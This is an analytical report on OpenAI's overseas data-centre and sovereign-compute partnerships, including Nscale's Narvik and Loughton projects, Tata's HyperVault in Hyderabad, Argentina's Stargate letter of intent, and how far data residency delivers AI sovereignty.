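Nscale also lost Microsoft, the planned customer for its second large British project, at Loughton in Essex. Loughton was not a Stargate site, and Nscale presented it separately from the work with OpenAI. The company planned to install 23,040 GPUs there by early 2027, drawing 50 MW at first.

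On 18 October 2026 *The Telegraph* reported that Microsoft had terminated the agreement. According to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026), grid officials had told Nscale that they could not supply enough power until the 2030s. Nscale replied that it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other sources of power, and that its other Microsoft contracts were unaffected. The episode partly supports OpenAI's complaint about British energy, though OpenAI had complained about price and the obstacle in Essex was the lack of a grid connection.

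Nscale kept signing customers after both setbacks. It filed for a New York listing on 18 September with $103.4 billion of customer commitments, of which up to $88.4 billion, or 85%, came from Microsoft and Anthropic. Anthropic's part is worth up to $44.6 billion. Teknisk Ukeblad reported in August that this capacity is to come from West Virginia, so it won't add compute in Europe. Microsoft and Google had both turned down the deal, according to *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

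Most of this is still to be built. Dina (2026) reports in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* that the total had reached $105.8 billion by November, but only $6.4 billion of it was active. Nscale had lost $1.69 billion in nine months on revenue of $307.5 million, and its debt had risen from $78.9 million to $5.5 billion since the start of the year. It needs at least $30 billion more for the Anthropic campus.

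Nvidia, which supplies Nscale's chips and owns shares in the company, has committed $2 billion to Nscale's latest financing. Its support may now be less certain, because Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed these figures, and some investors expect Nvidia to make fewer such deals. Nscale has since postponed its listing until 2027, most likely March. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the building obstacles in Britain and Norway and to investors' wavering confidence in AI infrastructure.

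### What "sovereign" came to mean

Narvik does well on location, since the machines will be in Norway and under Norwegian regulators, who have already shown that they will use their powers. It also does fairly well on ownership, where it is more European than most cloud data centres in Europe. Nscale is British, its largest shareholder is Norwegian, and a joint venture with the regional energy group Nordkraft is to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. But Microsoft, the customer using the machines, is American, and European ownership of the data centre does little to protect the data Microsoft holds from American legal demands.

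The original promise has weakened most on access. Nscale has sold the first 230 MW, so it has no obvious way to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority there. They can still buy cloud services from Microsoft. Nscale could reserve a share of a later expansion for them, but it would have to do so before another large customer took all the capacity. The service also depends on Nvidia, which supplies the chips, and on Microsoft, which decides whether to keep serving European customers and has promised to fight any American order to stop.

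Aker has a different kind of control in mind, and told its investors in May 2026 that "owning the infrastructure means owning the chokepoints of the AI economy". This is partly true, because power and grid connections are scarce and whoever holds them can charge for them. But Nscale gave up much of that control over the Narvik site when it signed the long contracts that lenders wanted. As Eriksen's own comparison suggests, Norway gets something closer to the benefits of an aluminium smelter: jobs, tax and a buyer for its electricity.

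Britain's plan looked better on paper, since a British company would have run the machines in Britain, for work chosen because British jurisdiction mattered. OpenAI could still have withdrawn its models, and the US government could have restricted the chips. The plan for sovereign compute also depended on OpenAI, an American company, deciding to rent it. Without a customer, there are no Stargate machines, so questions about their location, ownership and use have no practical answer.

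The British government could have rented some of the capacity itself. Britain's first 8,000 GPUs would have been a slightly smaller project than the first phase at Narvik, which the partners priced at about $1 billion. If that price included the chips, as its size suggests, the British project would have cost roughly $900 million to build, and probably more to run than Narvik because of the price of electricity. A public contract on that scale would have been expensive, but it would have given Nscale an income to borrow against and British hospitals, universities and ministries the right to use the machines. Those institutions could have run open models even if OpenAI had stayed away.

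## India, Argentina and the other announced countries

OpenAI made a firmer promise in India than in Britain or Norway, where it had only expressed interest in becoming a customer. At a summit in Delhi on 18 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched its OpenAI for India programme and said it would be the first customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company. OpenAI will start with 100 MW and may expand to 1 GW. Argentina was promised more at the outset, up to 500 MW, but a year later it had only a letter of intent.

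### India: Tata builds and OpenAI rents

At the Norwegian project's rate of 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, 100 MW could power about 43,000 GPUs, more than the British plan would have reached at its largest. The two companies have a multi-year agreement, but outsiders can't tell how much it obliges OpenAI to pay. DataCentreNews UK reported that the companies had not disclosed the price, sites, construction timetable or suppliers.

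TCS created HyperVault, its data centre business, in 2025. Shinde writes in *TPG to pump $1 billion into TCS data centre business HyperVault* that TCS had never before invested in an industry that needs so much capital. TPG, an American investment firm, agreed in November 2025 to invest $1 billion. Together, the two companies committed up to 180 billion rupees over several years, or about $1.9 billion at the September 2026 exchange rate.

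That month TCS announced that HyperVault had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad, the capital of the southern state of Telangana, for a campus of up to 1 GW. HyperVault and its partners expect to invest up to 700 billion rupees, or $7.4 billion (The Express Tribune, *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion*, 2026).

This comes to $7.4 million per megawatt, about a seventh of the cost of the first phase at Narvik and a quarter of Stargate UAE's. Cheaper land and labour could hardly explain such a gap. Most likely, the Indian figure covers only the site, buildings, power and cooling, and customers will bring their own GPUs. Tata would then be OpenAI's landlord, while OpenAI or a cloud company working for it would own the most valuable equipment.

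The 100 MW first stage would be fairly easy to finance. At the Hyderabad rate, it would cost about $740 million, well within what TCS and TPG have committed. The full gigawatt would cost nearly four times their commitment, so HyperVault would need lenders, more investors or payments from customers.

Deepesh Kiran Nanda is chief executive and managing director of HyperVault, and K Krithivasan is chief executive of TCS. The most senior person involved is N Chandrasekaran, the chairman of both TCS and Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata Group. In its announcement, OpenAI promised a foundation for "India's sovereign AI infrastructure". In his statement there, Chandrasekaran spoke of "state-of-the-art AI infrastructure", of training young Indians and of India's ambition to lead the world in AI, but he did not use the word "sovereign" or say who would control the machines or the models.

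Krithivasan was more direct about the market, saying that Hyderabad had what TCS needed "to serve global customers". Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, came closest to an argument about sovereignty. He said that access to models and compute was becoming public infrastructure, and that having the compute in Telangana "gives us an advantage". But the announcement did not reserve any of that compute for the state's universities or hospitals.

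Sam Altman credited India with "strong government support", but OpenAI's announcement did not mention a grant, land or a purchase by the national government. The Telangana state government's role is clearer. Reddy discussed the project with Chandrasekaran in Davos in January 2026, and the state's industry minister, D. Sridhar Babu, led the negotiations. Babu said Telangana had competed with five other states, according to The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026). Nanda thanked the state for its support but did not say what that support was. Times of Oman's *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana* (2026) calls the agreement a memorandum of understanding, so its terms may still be open.

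Construction in Hyderabad had probably not begun by early December 2026. In September TCS said only that it had the land and would build in phases, in line with customer demand. It gave no start date and did not name OpenAI as a tenant. Hyderabad seems the most likely site for OpenAI's 100 MW, since TCS is designing the campus for "frontier AI companies" and the campus's maximum size matches the OpenAI agreement, but HyperVault could put OpenAI's machines elsewhere.

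### Argentina: still a letter of intent

President Javier Milei's office announced Stargate Argentina on 10 October 2025, two weeks before midterm elections. The planned data centre in Patagonia would have a capacity of up to 500 MW and cost up to $25 billion. OpenAI's *Argentina’s AI opportunity* (2025), published four days later, described a letter of intent "to explore" a large data centre and welcomed "the potential opportunity to become an offtaker", meaning a buyer of its capacity. It gave neither the 500 MW nor the $25 billion figure. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had led the company's delegation to Buenos Aires.

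The developer is Sur Energy, an Argentine company co-founded by Emiliano Kargieman, the founder of the satellite company Satellogic. Sur Energy was to assemble a consortium that included a cloud infrastructure company. A year later the partners had not named that company, according to AgendAR's *La IA y la Argentina* (2026).

In an interview recounted in *Chau GPT?* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026), Kargieman said investment funds would pay for the data centre and OpenAI would buy its computing power. Sur Energy was considering sites in the provinces of Neuquén, Río Negro and Chubut, and had arrangements with two power companies, Central Puerto and Genneia. It hoped to start building in 2026 and to open the first part by early 2027. Construction would employ thousands of people, but only about 100 would be needed afterwards. Kargieman said direct jobs were not the reason for the project.

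He also said that OpenAI had committed to buying the capacity, but OpenAI described only a "potential opportunity". The difference matters to the funds he was counting on, because they would be lending against income from a customer and OpenAI had not committed to providing any.

Milei's government is offering tax relief for large investments through a scheme called RIGI, after its Spanish initials. Kargieman said the project would be impossible without it. The government has since proposed a more generous version, the Súper RIGI, for industries that Argentina does not yet have. Universidad Austral's *Mega AI data centers* (2026) explains that it would cut income tax to 15% and remove import and export duties from the first day. The proposal has no environmental requirements, unlike similar schemes elsewhere in the region. La Nación's *El oficialismo consiguió aprobar en Diputados el Súper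 RIGI* (2026) reports that investments above $1 billion would receive the benefits for 30 years. The lower house passed the bill in June by 130 votes to 106. Rodríguez's *De Vaca muerta a los data centers* (2026) reports that by early December the bill was on the agenda for a special session of Congress that month.

The import exemption could be the most valuable part for an AI data centre, because imported chips and servers make up so much of the cost. A lower income tax rate helps only once the site makes a profit.

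Argentina's economy ministry said in May 2026 that nobody had submitted Stargate for approval. Darío Clemente, who tracks RIGI projects for an environmental organisation, said there was no reliable information about it beyond the original announcement, but that the project could revive if the new scheme passed. In October, AgendAR still knew of no final investment decision or construction.

The pending law may explain part of the delay, since a developer that expects better terms soon has good reason to wait. El Cronista reported that lawyers preparing applications expected data centres to be the first to use the Súper RIGI. But the law would not supply a cloud partner, a site or an offtake contract. AgendAR argues that global demand isn't the problem, since the largest American technology companies are spending more on infrastructure than ever. Those companies choose places with reliable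 power, a grid connection, fast permits and a long contract with an identifiable customer. Patagonia has wind and land, and the tax terms may soon be very good, but Sur Energy has yet to show that it can meet these requirements.

### South Korea, Australia, Germany and Japan

OpenAI made agreements with large companies in four other countries in 2025. The agreements differ in what the partners planned to build, and the plans may have changed since they were announced.

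| Country and date | Partner and leader | Plan at launch | Commitment at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, October 2025 | Samsung (Jay Y. Lee) and SK (Chey Tae-won) | Data centres outside the Seoul area, and more memory chips for Stargate | Agreements to explore sites; letters of intent on chips |
| Australia, December 2025 | NextDC (Craig Scroggie) | A$7 billion campus in Sydney | Memorandum of understanding |
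| Germany, September 2025 | SAP (Christian Klein) | OpenAI services for public bodies, on a cloud that SAP planned to expand to 4,000 GPUs | Launch planned for 2026 |
| Japan, February 2025 | SoftBank (Masayoshi Son) | Sales of OpenAI's technology to Japanese companies | Joint venture |

Only the Korean and Australian plans were for new data centres with OpenAI as a likely customer. South Korea's science ministry signed its own memorandum with OpenAI on finding sites. The Australian project resembles a Stargate site but is not part of Stargate.

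The German plan is much smaller. If its 4,000 GPUs each used as much power as those in the Norwegian project, they would draw about 9 MW, which is enough for a public service but far too little for a Stargate campus. The German government would mainly be a customer, which the British government never became. Japan's best-known connection to Stargate is an investment in the United States, where SoftBank is a founding partner in the programme. SoftBank's joint venture with OpenAI mainly sells software and predates OpenAI for Countries by three months.

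South Korea has a kind of leverage the other countries lack, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's advanced memory, which Nvidia's GPUs need to work. If the United States restricted chips or services to Korea, it would put its own memory supply at risk, though this leverage doesn't give Korea control over OpenAI's models. Abu Dhabi's leverage comes from its investments, which would probably be easier to replace than Korean memory.

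### Agreements without a data centre

Some of OpenAI's partner countries are not getting any computing hardware. The first members of its Education for Countries scheme were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and CRUI, the association of Italian university rectors. OpenAI offers members wider access to its tools, training and certificates for students and teachers, and research on how AI affects learning. Its November 2026 agreement with Chile, which covers civil servants and start-ups, is similar.

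These arrangements are much easier to carry out than a Stargate project. OpenAI can serve a school in Slovakia from an existing data centre, so it doesn't have to wait for a builder, a grid connection or an export licence. The country gets something useful quickly, but it also becomes more reliant on a foreign supplier and gains no compute of its own.

OpenAI's agreements in India cover both data centre capacity and software. It is renting from HyperVault and providing more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences to Indian educational institutions. Tata plans to give its employees the business version of ChatGPT, starting with hundreds of thousands of people at TCS. Tata is therefore both a supplier to OpenAI and one of its largest customers, which gives each company a reason to maintain the relationship. People can start using the software well before the data centre is ready.

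### Osborne's "capability overhang"

George Osborne made the case for adopting AI in an essay that OpenAI published under his name in January 2026. He argued that AI can already do far more than most people use it for, a gap he called the "capability overhang". He said countries that close this gap will become more productive, while the rest may fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. He therefore argued that governments should bring AI into schools, workplaces and public services now.

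His evidence came from how people use OpenAI's products. The typical "power user" used about seven times as much of the products' advanced "thinking capabilities" as the typical user. Among more than 70 countries with the highest use of ChatGPT, some used three times as much per person as others. Income did not fully explain the gap, since Vietnam and Pakistan were among the leading users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

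The figures are good evidence that people use ChatGPT very differently, but weaker evidence that countries are losing out. Heavy use of a product does not necessarily mean higher output, and Osborne says in his essay that the gains are real but does not measure them. The ChatGPT data leaves out work done with rival systems or open models, so a country that had moved its ministries to open models could appear to lag on this measure while using AI very well. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the claim that countries are losing out, because it sells the remedy.

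Osborne is still probably right that access alone isn't enough. A hospital that doesn't know what to do with AI won't gain much from a nearby data centre. But this weakens the argument for Stargate abroad, because if most countries underuse the AI they can already reach over the internet, a shortage of local machines is not their most urgent problem. Osborne did include "AI-ready infrastructure" among the things countries should build, and more use would eventually increase demand for it.

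The programme seems to have shifted towards adoption during 2026. Osborne's essay announced new work on health, skills, cybersecurity and disaster response, as well as education. By June a third of the programme's initiatives dealt only with education, and the Abu Dhabi agreements of November were mostly about using AI in government and business. Osborne's essay came out before OpenAI retreated from its British and Norwegian plans in April, so the shift did not begin as a substitute for failed data centres.

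OpenAI still intends to build abroad, however. It announced the HyperVault agreement four weeks after Osborne's essay, and work continued in Abu Dhabi. It has become more willing to offer countries services without building data centers there, and its sites abroad still depend on a local partner that can pay for them. Tata and Abu Dhabi can probably finance at least the early stages, but Sur Energy has not yet shown that it can.

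### What data residency leaves out

OpenAI's most concrete sovereignty promise in the Indian agreement is data residency, which means storing and processing a customer's data inside the country. OpenAI says its most advanced models will run in India, respond faster and meet the rules for government and other critical work. This would benefit banks and ministries that are not allowed to send their records abroad, because they could then use the models.

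The value of the promise depends on the contract. Storing files in India is easier than processing every request there. A provider could do both and still keep account details abroad or let engineers in another country maintain the system, so a ministry would need to ask about each of these separately.

Even complete data residency settles only the first of the four questions about sovereign compute, which is where the machines are. American courts may still be able to demand data that OpenAI controls in Hyderabad, and the company can change a model, raise its price or withdraw it even if all the data stays in India. Residency also does not entitle Indian users to the capacity, so OpenAI could use spare machines there to answer requests from other countries unless its contract says otherwise.

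Germany's plan goes somewhat further, because a German company, SAP, would run the service for public bodies on its Delos cloud. But Delos uses Microsoft's technology, and the models would still be OpenAI's.

India's best chance of more control may be the planned Hyderabad campus. HyperVault is a subsidiary of an Indian company, and OpenAI's first 100 MW would take up only a tenth of the campus. Tata could rent part of the rest to Indian universities, companies or ministries, which could run open models on their own machines. They would still need to buy GPUs, probably from Nvidia, and sign up before larger foreign customers filled the site.
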